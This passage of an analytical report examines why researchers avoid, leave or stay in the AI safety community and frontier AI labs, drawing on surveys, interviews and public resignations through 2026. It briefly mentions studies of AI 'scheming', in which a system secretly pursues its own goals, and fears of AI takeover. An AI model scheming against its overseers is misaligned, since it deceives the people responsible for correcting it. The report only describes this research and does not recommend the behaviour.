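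A critic in the comments claimed that by the end of the programme, half of MATS's participants could not really say why AI might be an existential risk. The MATS author disputed this and said that participants' technical ability had risen steadily, though they probably spent more time on experiments and less on strategy than three years earlier. If both are partly right, MATS has been gaining engineers and losing people who like to debate existential risk, which might make the community seem less strange to outsiders.

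Information about who stays is even scarcer. MATS surveyed its alumni in 2025 but warns that the survey was voluntary and attracted the more successful ones, so it would probably overstate how many stay in the field. MATS would also have to ask people why they left, because counting them wouldn't show whether they disliked the community or found a better-paid job.

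## Interviews and small surveys of researchers

Several people have used interviews, emailed surveys and conversations at conferences to find out why researchers kept away from AI safety or quit a job in AI, because counting applicants can't explain these choices. Their results depend heavily on whom they asked, and most asked people who were still in the field.

### What insiders regard as mistakes

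*Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the safety research non-profit FAR.AI, reports on 17 interviews with AI safety experts held between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer chose them for their seniority, their variety of opinions and backgrounds, and how easy they were to reach. All of them accepted, at least to some degree, that AI could be an existential risk. Several criticised MIRI, which had no chance to reply because none of the staff the interviewer approached were available.

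One question was whether the AI safety community had made any big mistakes.

| Mistake | Interviewees who raised it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Relying too much on abstract arguments | 9 |
| Being too insular | 8 |
| Communicating poorly with the wider world | 6 |
| Helping to bring about OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind | 5 |
| Pushing views that are too extreme or weird | 4 |
| Deferring to a few leading thinkers | 4 |
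| Being too close to the leading AI companies | 3 |
| Neglecting public opinion and policy | 3 |

The interviewees raised these subjects themselves, so those who didn't mention weird views may still have thought them harmful.

They meant several things by "insular". Two wanted better relations with AI ethics researchers, two wanted more contact with universities, and two thought that computer scientists in the community undervalued other disciplines. Another two thought that jargon such as "x-risk" and "HPMOR" (the initials of Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story) put newcomers off and gave the community "culty vibes". Holly Elmore, who founded the US branch of the campaign group PauseAI, suspected that rationalists had kept to themselves on purpose. She remembered people complaining that too many stupid or irrational newcomers were joining and that AI safety had become less fun.

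The four who worried about extreme or weird views gave examples such as Yudkowsky's confidence that things will go wrong and PauseAI's protests. One interviewee, David Krueger, explicitly disagreed. Krueger, the AI professor who told Transformer that academics had dismissed the community as "very fringe", thought the community was too timid. He argued that a phrase like "AI might take over" gets attention and states the concern clearly. The AI researcher Richard Ngo explained outsiders' mistrust differently. He said the community was always trying to gain money, secrecy and influence over companies and governments, which would alarm people however normal its members seemed.

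These people were all guessing how outsiders react, not describing being put off themselves. The bettors in Rethink Priorities' markets mostly guessed wrong about such reactions.

### The charge of insularity

Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues studied the community from outside, examining its activities instead of interviewing people. Princeton CITP lists these activities as online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. The results appeared in 2024 in an issue of the journal First Monday about AI and power. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) quotes the issue's editors complaining that a small group of industrialists limits what computer scientists can say in their own publications, so readers can expect a critical tone.

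Ahmed and her colleagues argue that these activities reinforce each other, because those that produce the community's knowledge also recruit and train its members. For example, a student might read a forecast on a forum, take career advice from people who believe it, and win a prize for an essay on its implications, which would help persuade the next student.

Most academic fields also train their own recruits and award their own prizes, so this pattern isn't enough to show that the community's conclusions are wrong. The researchers also didn't measure how many people it put off. Their work does identify where a newcomer would absorb the community's beliefs, which an outsider needs to know to judge whether members reached their opinions independently.

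Transformer makes the more specific complaint that outsiders scrutinize the community's research too little. Many alignment researchers publish first, or only, on LessWrong. To join its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum, a researcher must earn "significant trust" from existing members, and doing alignment research for a living doesn't automatically qualify anyone. In a 2023 post, Krueger listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing in the usual places: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and they were too busy. He also wrote that LessWrong's unsupported claims had led some established academics to conclude that its users were at the peak of "mount stupid", confident because they knew so little.

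The article reports that specialists in language processing have complained about newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour. They say these newcomers ignore academic conferences and so "rediscover" methods that already exist. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm for this work "misguided" and attributed it to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Another group of researchers examined studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. They warned that a small set of overlapping authors had written most of these studies, and that people who already fear rogue AI may too readily see scheming in ambiguous behaviour. They compared this with mistakes in research on ape language 50 years ago, though they take the risk of scheming seriously.

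These complaints matter more to the community's credibility than jargon or group houses do. A reader who learns that the same few people wrote most of the papers on scheming has reason not to count each paper as an independent finding, whatever she thinks of the researchers' manners.

The same caution applies to the critics. Krueger and FAR.AI's founder, Adam Gleave, both spoke to Transformer and to the FAR.AI interviewer, so the two sources agree partly because they draw on the same people. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also pays for much of the field. This gives Transformer a reason to go easy on the community, so its criticism is a little more believable.

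### The defence of a close community

People inside the community defend its closeness mainly because it saves time. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been vetting applicants for a new team, told Transformer that he had to check a stranger's background but could just message someone he knew. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months at the frontier of AI "is like three years in the rest of the world".

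The usual alternative, peer review, also works badly in computer science. Reviewers are unpaid and overworked, and enough of them now have ChatGPT do their reviewing that ICML, one of the main conferences, has condemned the practice. Researchers across machine learning post their papers online before anyone reviews them. So the safety community is less unusual in avoiding peer review than its critics sometimes imply, though its papers may still reach fewer sceptical readers.

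Another defence is the community's history. Transformer notes that safety researchers worked almost alone for close to a decade, and that federal funding agencies still have little interest in alignment research. People who wanted to work on it had to rely on each other and on the few donors who cared, and they naturally became friends. Evan Hubinger, one of the FAR.AI interviewees, similarly defended MIRI's abstract theorising, saying that when MIRI did much of that work, there were no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on.

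This history explains how the community became close, but it's a weaker reason for staying that way now that universities are interested in safety research. Naomi Saphra, who compared academics' earlier attitude to the suspicion people feel toward religious recruiters, now calls safety research a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments.

The argument about speed depends on when advanced AI will arrive. Someone who expects it within two years can reasonably think that writing journal papers wastes time, while someone who expects it in 30 years will see people skipping the checks that made other sciences reliable. A community can't persuade the second person by justifying its methods with a forecast that person doesn't accept.

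Trust has a similar drawback. Friends share results quickly because they believe each other, but an outsider wants to know what a skeptic found when checking the work.

### Academics who listened but didn't switch

*Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (2022) describes between 100 and 200 conversations that Hobbhahn had while he was a doctoral student in Tübingen, Germany, mostly with other doctoral students in Europe. He gave talks, chatted to colleagues and stood beside a poster headed "AI safety introduction—questions welcome" at two events for doctoral students in machine learning. He didn't sample people systematically, and those who stopped to talk were probably more curious than those who walked past. The findings are his own impressions of what people said.

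Most people were more open to the subject than he expected. But they disliked alarmism and took him less seriously when he began with existential risk. He thought some suspected him of wanting attention. They were more interested when he began with a technical problem, such as how little anyone understands about what happens inside a neural network.

Even those who agreed the problem was important rarely changed what they worked on. Doctoral students need publications to get their next job, and they feared they couldn't publish safety research or that other academics wouldn't take them seriously. Many preferred to describe their existing research so that it sounded more like AI safety. They were more willing to consider a path when Hobbhahn offered one that started from what they already did.

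Professors and postdoctoral researchers were quicker to dismiss the subject, though he spoke to only a handful of professors. He suggested this was because their status depended on their current field, they had less reason to listen to a student, and years of disappointing AI systems had made them sceptical of big claims. None of these explanations involves disliking the people in AI safety.

Some of Hobbhahn's other observations suggest that presentation mattered. People tended not to take a blog post seriously when he sent them one, but they did take a paper seriously, even if nobody had reviewed it. He also found the conversations much easier than three years earlier. He thought this was because AI systems had become good enough for people to imagine the danger, the community had learned to explain itself in academic language, and more respected academics were working on the problem. He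 also acknowledged that he might simply have become better at explaining it.

Another academic, who had discussed AI safety with 30 to 50 faculty members over six years, said the best argument depended on the listener's politics. Left-leaning colleagues responded more to algorithmic bias and unemployment, and libertarians to censorship and military misuse. Conservatives were often surprisingly receptive to existential risk, because they tend to see civilisation as fragile.

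Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher, interviewed nearly 100 AI researchers more systematically. According to *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, which pools several surveys from 2021 and 2022, only 39% of them had heard of AI alignment, so the other 61% can't have avoided it because they disliked the people who worked on it. Asked whether they would work on alignment, some said they would or had already tried, while others felt unqualified or thought the subject needed more literature. The same analysis found that researchers with five years' experience or less saw more risk in advanced AI than senior researchers did, which fits Hobbhahn's impression.

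### Who knows the safety concepts

Severin Field suspected that unfamiliarity with the subject explains much of the scepticism among experts about existential risk from AI. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, he emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the NeurIPS conference, and about 10% replied. He also approached roughly 100 doctoral students, 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that paid for his study. The 111 respondents were mostly academics, and about one in ten worked on AI safety.

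He asked how well they knew several ideas from AI safety. The table shows how many had never heard of each idea or had only heard of it.

| Concept | Meaning | Unfamiliar (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment problem | Getting AI to pursue human values and interests | 33 |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI systems that are more capable than people | 58 |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same means, such as self-preservation | 63 |
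| Coherent extrapolated volition | Having AI pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77 |

The respondents least worried about AI risk were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts. Of the respondents familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field concludes that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

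His evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. Part of this small correlation probably comes from the safety researchers, who knew the vocabulary and were much more worried than the others. People may also learn these terms because they are already worried about AI.

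Field's test also measured contact with a particular community. Yudkowsky wrote the paper that introduced coherent extrapolated volition, and a researcher could know a lot about how AI systems fail without having seen the phrase. Someone who found LessWrong irritating and stopped reading it would score badly on the test, so dislike could lead to unfamiliarity, just as unfamiliarity could lead to dislike.

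The short texts that Field gave his respondents did not clearly change their opinions. A little reading might have helped if ignorance were the main obstacle, but one passage is too little to make up for years of not reading the literature. A few of the written comments suggest that the style of argument was a problem. One respondent said that extending a trend line into the future "smells strongly" of the futurist Ray Kurzweil's thinking, and another saw "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Neither mentioned the authors' private lives.

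About 77% of Field's respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% thought that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. Experts already interested in safety may have been more likely to reply, which would raise the first figure and lower the second.

### What worries researchers most

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger survey, by a team at University College London, that asked researchers for their own concerns. The team collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted AI papers to a preprint site since 2020. In the summer of 2024 they emailed 99,516 of these people, chosen at random, and analysed 4,260 responses. About 7.6% of those invited responded, 77% of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and the survey was only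 in English.

One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The researchers assigned each of 3,718 answers to up to three categories.

| Worry | Share of answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6 |
| Misuse | 9.9 |
| Misinformation | 8.8 |
| Jobs | 7.1 |
| Hype | 5.1 |
| Alignment and control | 4.0 |
| Existential risk | 3.4 |
| Superintelligent or sentient AI | 2.0 |
| Loss of human agency | 1.0 |

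O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that AI researchers are much more "normal" than the public debate suggests, and they use the 3% figure to counter the safety community's focus on speculative risks. That figure depends on a narrow category. If the last four rows of the table all count as the community's concerns, the share could be as high as 10.4%, or lower if some answers fell into more than one of those rows.

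Asking researchers for one worry also leaves out their other worries. In a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, roughly 40% of AI researchers put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from AI above 10%. O'Donovan and colleagues object that such surveys treat researchers as forecasters and don't let them raise other concerns, and they point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. Their criticism of the framing is fair, but the two results don't contradict each other. A researcher could think there is a 10% chance of catastrophe and still worry more about fraud, because fraud is already happening.

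The survey suggests that many researchers disagree with the safety community about the technology, which could explain academic reluctance. Hobbhahn and Field mostly leave this explanation out. In 2024, 51% of respondents thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was inevitable and 24% did not. Among the sceptics, 10% named hype as their greatest worry, compared with 2% of those who thought AGI inevitable. An academic who expects AI to remain an ordinary tool has little reason to work on preventing an AI takeover, even if the people inviting them are pleasant. AI has advanced a good deal since then, so some of the sceptics may have changed their minds.

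Most of the researchers also thought the technology industry has too much influence over AI research priorities, and around 9% of answers were about the concentration of power, the pursuit of profit or the behaviour of large technology companies. These objections are closer to Satya Nadella's worry about losing "social permission" than to complaints about strange founders.

### Did culture or careers keep academics away?

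Hobbhahn's conversations are the best evidence that career incentives mattered most. People who accepted the argument still didn't change their research. If dislike of the community had been the main obstacle, they should have objected before accepting the argument. Applications to safety programmes also grew as pay rose and AI systems improved, which fits an explanation based on incentives.

But a researcher's career depends on what colleagues think of their work. The doctoral students who feared that others wouldn't take them seriously may have had no objection to the AI safety community themselves. If their supervisors thought that LessWrong users were at the peak of "mount stupid", that opinion could still keep the students away. The community's reputation would then affect them through career incentives, and a survey that allowed each person only one reason would record only the incentives.

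Unfamiliarity is also connected with culture. Academics mostly read papers from journals, conferences and preprint sites, so a community that publishes on its own forums, in its own vocabulary, will stay unfamiliar to them even if nobody finds it strange. The community chose those habits partly for good reasons, including speed, but they made its work harder for academics to find and check.

Any new field lacks journals, jobs and senior supporters at first, so academics would probably have been slow to enter AI safety even if its founders had been conventional professors. The cultural explanation is strongest for people who dismissed the subject before hearing the argument, such as the colleagues Krueger and Saphra remember, but they are also the least likely to stop at a poster or answer an emailed survey about AI risk.

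Hobbhahn's experience with blog posts and papers suggests a test that would avoid this problem. Researchers could send the same argument to a random sample of academics, as a LessWrong post for half of them and as a preprint with a university address for the rest, and count how many read it and replied. If the preprint did much better, the community would be losing readers because of its habits. If both did equally badly, publishing in more conventional places wouldn't help much.

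### Why people leave industry teams

People in the AI industry have mainly described its culture at work. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include large technology companies, interviewed people about why women and members of other disadvantaged groups leave AI teams. Its *Current Study and Methodology* says the researchers recruited interviewees through the organisation's professional network, mainly in autumn 2020 and spring 2021, and paid each of them $75.

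*Attrition of Workers with Minoritized Identities on AI Teams* (Brown, Park and colleagues, 2022) describes 40 participants, although its summary gives 43. Thirty worked on teams in the United States, 25 were women and 15 were engineers or research scientists. The group also included managers and people responsible for diversity programmes.

The interviewees gave three main reasons for leaving: a toxic working environment, prejudice and a lack of opportunities to develop. One told Partnership on AI that her team "felt like a war zone", where colleagues tried to tear each other down to get ahead. Another knew several people on a high-pressure product team who had taken medical leave for stress and burnout. A woman of colour said that a business partner had told her and a female colleague that women were better at planning dinners, and that they had to bring their manager to three meetings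 before he recognised how sexist the partner was.

Brown (2022), in *After the Offer*, adds that people often left, or wanted to leave, because their values didn't match their employer's. Many had gone into AI to do good and were disappointed when their organisations didn't act on the values they advertised. This resembles the motive of a safety researcher who resigns because a company is reckless, but these interviewees talked mostly about diversity and the social effects of AI.

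Managers strongly influenced whether people stayed. One participant, whom a colleague had talked over in a meeting, praised a manager for messaging her afterwards to say she had heard her point. Another stayed because of a good manager, an interesting team and a belief that the work would help people she cared about. Pay could keep people in a hostile team for a while, but some wanted to leave as soon as the pay no longer seemed worth it.

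The researchers set out to study disadvantaged workers, so they had no comparable group of white men who had left. Men might also complain of stolen credit and poor managers. Brown and colleagues cite a 2017 Kapor Center study of the whole technology industry that gives some evidence that the experience differs. In that study, 30% of Black, Latina and Indigenous women who had left technology jobs said their employer had unfairly passed them over for promotion, a significantly higher share than among workers from majority groups.

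The interviews took place before ChatGPT made AI executives famous, and the questions were about teams and employers, so participants had little reason to mention a chief executive's public image. Some people who left a team stayed in AI. The woman who compared her old team to a war zone had joined another, where she said managers made sure everyone got credit for their work.

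## Researchers who left, kept their distance or spoke from inside

The people Partnership on AI interviewed left their teams without telling the public. Other researchers have left AI companies publicly, and commentators often cite them as proof that the culture of AI drives good people away. In their own explanations, most objected to what their employer was building, selling or refusing to publish, and they rarely mentioned how colleagues lived, dressed or talked.

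The two kinds of complaint overlap, because social culture includes a group's values and ways of working. A researcher who complains that her colleagues care more about speed than safety is partly criticizing their culture. But hiring people with more ordinary hobbies wouldn't address her complaint, so it matters which kind of complaint a case supports.

### Google, 2020 to 2023

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's AI ethics team. In December 2020, managers told Gebru to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models, the technology behind later chatbots, or remove the names of Google employees from it. She replied with conditions for staying. Google announced that it had accepted her resignation, but Gebru said it had fired her. Shortly before her departure, she had emailed colleagues that writing documents about diversity was pointless when nobody held the leadership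 to account. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, accusing her of moving confidential files out of the company. She had been searching her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

Both women complained about Google's culture, specifically its treatment of women and Black employees, but a dispute over research turned the conflict into a crisis. Neither left the field. Gebru founded an independent research institute and became one of the best-known critics of both the AI industry and the AI safety community. Mitchell joined Hugging Face.

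Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, at 75. He said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider how his comments would affect Google, which he thought had acted responsibly. He also felt he was getting too old for technical work. His reasons had nothing to do with how his colleagues behaved. He is a clear case of a researcher whose public influence grew after leaving. He signed the extinction statement that month and won a Nobel Prize in 2024.

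### OpenAI, 2024

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI then disbanded the team. Leike criticized how the company worked, writing that "safety culture and processes" had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He moved to Anthropic within weeks. NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026) mentions his remark along with other departures. Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AI, and started his own company.

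Two less senior researchers were blunter. Daniel Kokotajlo said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, and he refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although he expected to lose his shares as a result. William Saunders told a US Senate committee that he had "lost faith" in the ability of OpenAI's leaders to make responsible decisions on their own, according to Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate*.

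In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published a letter complaining that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. The Hill reported that six of them withheld their names.

### The resignations of 2026

*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported in February that safety researchers had publicly quit OpenAI and Anthropic in the same week. One was Mrinank Sharma, the head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, who planned to study poetry. He wrote that staff were under constant pressure to set aside what mattered most, but he gave no examples. Landymore complained about this in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*.

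Two people left Google over its April contract to let the US military use its AI for classified work. One of them, René Mayrhofer, a security leader and a pacifist, resigned and wrote that Google's management had lost its moral compass. eWeek's *Google Security Leader Resigns, Says Company Has 'Lost Its Moral Compass'* reports his view that the company's earlier commitments had attracted engineers and researchers who wanted to serve the public interest. If he is right, a company's ethical reputation affects who applies, though he was judging from his own experience.

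Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, tried to change the deal before leaving. He got more than 250 colleagues to back a petition and sent a 25-page alternative to the chief executive, Demis Hassabis. He writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that senior policy staff let the proposal lapse and that Google accepted weaker restrictions than OpenAI had. Google says it still opposes domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without proper human oversight. Turner replies that those commitments aren't binding.

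Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in early September reached far more people. Coxon, a 27-year-old who trained models, wrote that neither OpenAI, his previous employer, nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports his view that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first". Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety in his four months there, but he feared that the race would eventually force it to.

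Coxon also claimed that many executives and senior researchers word their statements carefully to sound sensible in the press and admit their fears in private, according to the Turkish version of his post in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*. This roughly matches the advice in the theory of weirdness points. If he is right, fear of seeming odd has made insiders' public warnings milder than their private opinions.

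David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, had quit by early October. He argued in *The Atlantic* that AI companies should be run like nuclear plants, according to Constantin's (2026) *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*.

Zarkesh (2026) left Anthropic quietly and explained why about three months later, in November. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* is the most informative of these accounts about culture. Zarkesh believes that the company's leaders and staff are sincerely altruistic, and that this is part of the problem. In Zarkesh's view, if they think Anthropic is more responsible than its rivals, they have a moral reason to keep it ahead, and so to compromise on safety when caution would slow it down. They also have a reason to keep thinking badly of OpenAI, because a kinder view would make their own haste harder to justify.

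Zarkesh adds that biases are hard to notice when intelligent, well-meaning colleagues share them, and didn't see the extent of this "motivated reasoning" until after leaving. Coxon had made a similar observation in September, telling Mills that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" at the company about OpenAI and China. The two accounts may not be independent, since Zarkesh spent the intervening months talking to hundreds of people in and around the industry. Zarkesh and Coxon both describe a culture of shared belief, and neither reports disliking their colleagues. Zarkesh also credits Anthropic with letting outside evaluators in and delaying its next large training run.

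### People who refused the label

Some people keep working on AI but reject the communities that grew up around its risks. Émile Torres, a philosopher who once wrote in support of longtermism, became one of its fiercest critics, objecting mainly to the movement's ethics and intellectual history. In 2024, Torres and Gebru argued in *First Monday* that the pursuit of human-level AI has roots in eugenics. By turning against longtermism, Torres gained a wider audience outside the movement but lost most of the audience within it.

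Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, is one of the few respected academics to mention the community's manner. He had known Yudkowsky and other rationalists for almost 20 years without calling himself one, and worked on safety research at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024. In a 2025 blog post titled "Guess I'm a Rationalist Now", he acknowledged that the group had some of the vibes of a cult with Yudkowsky as its guru. After attending a conference in Berkeley, he decided that the group was no more like a cult than the early Royal Society had been.

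The community's image may have made Aaronson slower to adopt a label, but it didn't keep him from the research. He had also doubted for years that anyone could make useful progress on AI safety, which is enough to explain much of the delay.

### Speaking from inside

Staff can also voice objections to their employer without leaving. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. A GitHub user's copy of the list of signatories from that day (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 names, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By September, according to Nolan, the total had passed 1,300.

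A small share of staff signed the letter. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the AI blogger Zvi, quotes Andrew Trask's estimates that 9.8% signed at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn. The Google DeepMind figure is probably too high, because some of the signatories worked in other parts of Google. Senior people were the best represented, and the signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

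Most of them were hardly rebelling by signing. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, and Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories (24%) were anonymous. That is a smaller share than in 2024, when six of 13 were anonymous, but it suggests some people still saw a risk in being named.

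The signatories also disagreed with one another. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hoped the government's tools would not be excessive, while Danny Sawyer of Google warned that a badly planned slowdown could do more harm than good. Few of the 70 public comments criticised an employer, though Swante Scholz wrote that he worried Google was contributing to a race that made catastrophe more likely. Nate Soares of MIRI thought the statement was "softpedaling" the danger, but its modest wording let people with different opinions sign, as with the extinction statement of 2023.

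In early September, the sponsors of three state AI laws called for "coordinated initiatives to pace the frontier" in a statement from the New York State Assembly (2026). They may have borrowed the phrase from the letter, but it was in wide use by then.

The staff had less success when their leaders disagreed with them. Earlier in 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees had signed a letter urging limits on military AI (TechRadar, *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*), but both companies made deals with the Pentagon anyway. Fortune (2026) reported in May that, of the leading AI companies, only Anthropic had refused the terms. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin calls the record of protest "pretty remarkable" and argues that it works because companies fear losing staff and recruits, but the Pentagon contracts are a counterexample.

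Coxon signed the July statement and resigned six weeks later, speaking out before leaving as Hirschman's theory would suggest. Two of his senior colleagues publicly agreed with him and stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10% and said the company had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." Both could say this without losing their jobs, which is a point in favour of Anthropic's culture.

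### What happened to their influence

| What they did | Who | Main reason given | Public influence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left the employer but not the field | Gebru and Mitchell, Google, 2020–21 | Research dispute, and treatment of minority staff | Rose; both are leading critics of the industry |
| | Hinton, Google, 2023 | Freedom to warn about AI, and age | Rose sharply |
| | Leike, OpenAI, 2024 | Safety | Stayed high, in a senior post at Anthropic |
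| | Kokotajlo and Saunders, OpenAI, 2024 | Safety | Rose, most of all for Kokotajlo |
| | Turner, Google DeepMind, 2026 | Military contract | Rose |
| Left the employer; next step unclear | Robinson, OpenAI, and Zarkesh, Anthropic, 2026 | Safety; for Zarkesh, also shared bias | Too early to judge |
| Left the field | Sharma, Anthropic, 2026 | Pressure on values | Brief attention, some of it mocking |
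| | Coxon, Anthropic, 2026 | Safety and the race between companies | Rose from almost nothing to national television |
| Stayed but dropped or refused the label | Torres | Ethics of longtermism | Rose outside the movement |
| | Aaronson, until 2025 | Cult-like image, and doubts about the research | Little change |
| Stayed and spoke | Hubinger and Marks, Anthropic, 2026 | Safety | Rose |

Coxon said he was leaving the industry altogether, though he remained in the public debate about AI.

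Sharma and Coxon left the same company seven months apart with similar warnings, which makes them the most useful comparison. Sharma had the better credentials, but his letter had footnotes, ended with a poem and cited a book on "CosmoErotic Humanism". PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* mocked all of this and speculated that his shares had just vested. Coxon wrote plainly and told Mills that the word "doom" was "kind of silly". His post had over 170 million views within about a week, according to Understanding AI, and CNN, CBS and Fox News interviewed him.

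An odd manner may lose a speaker attention, but three other things could also account for the difference here. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) credits the timing, since the attack on Hugging Face and a striking mathematical result from OpenAI had alarmed people over the summer. Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so it was harder to accuse him of talking up the company for profit, although he still owned shares in OpenAI. Within days, Hubinger and Marks confirmed part of what he said.

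Coxon's ties to the AI safety community didn't stop people from believing him, perhaps because few knew of them. He had spent his early adulthood among London's rationalists but had no public profile in the community, according to Newsit's *Τζέικομπ Κόξον*. Supporters of faster AI development still claimed that his exit was part of an organised plan. His case suggests that someone from an unpopular subculture can be widely believed if the audience doesn't associate him with it.

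The companies' own warnings had not had this effect. Newton (2026), in *The AI safety vibe shift*, mentions that listeners can suspect executives of marketing their products, shifting blame or seeking rules that suit them. He discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

### Did the moderates leave first?

According to Yudkowsky's theory of evaporative cooling, a group's doubters leave first and the rest become more extreme. Whether the cases fit the theory depends on which belief defines the group. If that belief is that AI is extremely dangerous, the theory does not fit the AI companies. In 2024 Kokotajlo put the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70%. He was among the most worried people at OpenAI, so his departure made the average employee there slightly less worried.

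The theory fits better if the shared belief is that the company is right to keep building. Coxon and Zarkesh had come to doubt that and left Anthropic, while Hubinger, who thinks the danger is real, stayed. In that case, the departures left Anthropic's staff a little more united behind the company's strategy and made Zarkesh's complaint about shared bias a little more justified.

A few departures can hardly change the average opinion at a large company, though. Suppose that 1,000 employees put the chance of catastrophe at 10% on average, and ten who put it at 70% resign. The average among the other 990 falls to 9.4%. Departures can have a much larger effect on a small team. If five members of a team of 20 say 70% and the other 15 say 10%, the average falls from 25% to 10% when the five leave. The theory therefore applies better to OpenAI's Superalignment team than to OpenAI as a whole.

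Companies also hire new staff, and two years after its safety researchers left, OpenAI had 330 employees on the first day's list of signatories, including its head of safety, so the departures had not removed everyone who worried. Leike, one of those who left, signed as an employee of Anthropic, and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who also left in 2024, signed as chief scientist of Thinking Machines, another AI company. Departures like these may sort people between companies more than they drive them out of AI. Anthropic's higher share of signatories is consistent with that, but the share could also be higher because its chief executive signed and because it had recruited worried people from the start.

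The evidence about the AI safety community is even thinner. Torres left as a critic, while Aaronson, a moderate, moved closer to the community as the technology improved. Two opposite cases don't amount to a test, and neither the companies nor the community has published the risk estimates that a proper test would need.

### The exits nobody hears about

Famous cases can't show how often culture drives people out, because only some kinds of departure become famous. LinkedIn listed 5,567 Anthropic employees in July 2026. If 5% of them left in a year, which is only an assumption, Sharma, Coxon and Zarkesh would make up about 1% of roughly 278 departures. PC Gamer names three others who left Anthropic around the same time as Sharma and stayed in or around the AI industry, without a manifesto that would attract reporters.

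Zarkesh would also have gone unnoticed without the November letter. According to Landymore, Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher at OpenAI, told colleagues in an internal message that the company was turning his team into a propaganda arm, then left without a public statement. The confidentiality agreements that employees complained about in 2024 would have hidden other cases.

People are also selective about the reasons they give for leaving. A researcher who resigns over the fate of humanity is taken seriously, while one who says she couldn't stand her colleagues sounds petty and may offend her next employer. Landymore notes that resignation letters often also advertise whatever the writer does next. Partnership on AI's interviews, which promised no publicity, produced many more complaints about bullying and prejudice than these public letters did. People may therefore leave because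 of culture more often than the famous cases suggest.

People who never joined the field leave even less evidence. A student who goes to one AI safety meeting, finds the people insufferable and takes a job in banking has no reason to write an open letter, and no employer records her as a loss. To find her, a researcher would have to survey students before they chose a career and follow up with those who went elsewhere.

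## Arguments over whether risk advocates deserve a hearing

Jacob Coxon's resignation brought risk advocates their largest audience yet and revived old arguments for ignoring them. Writers on the left said warnings about extinction were advertising. President Trump called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax", and his allies blamed a network of rich donors.

Much of this argument was about the people giving the warnings. Critics accused them of selling something, taking somebody's money or belonging to a disreputable movement. Such facts can't make a warning false, and to argue that they do is the genetic fallacy. But they matter to a listener who has to take the warning on trust. They also matter when deciding who should choose what to do about AI, because someone can be right about a risk without being entitled to make that choice.

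### Warnings as marketing

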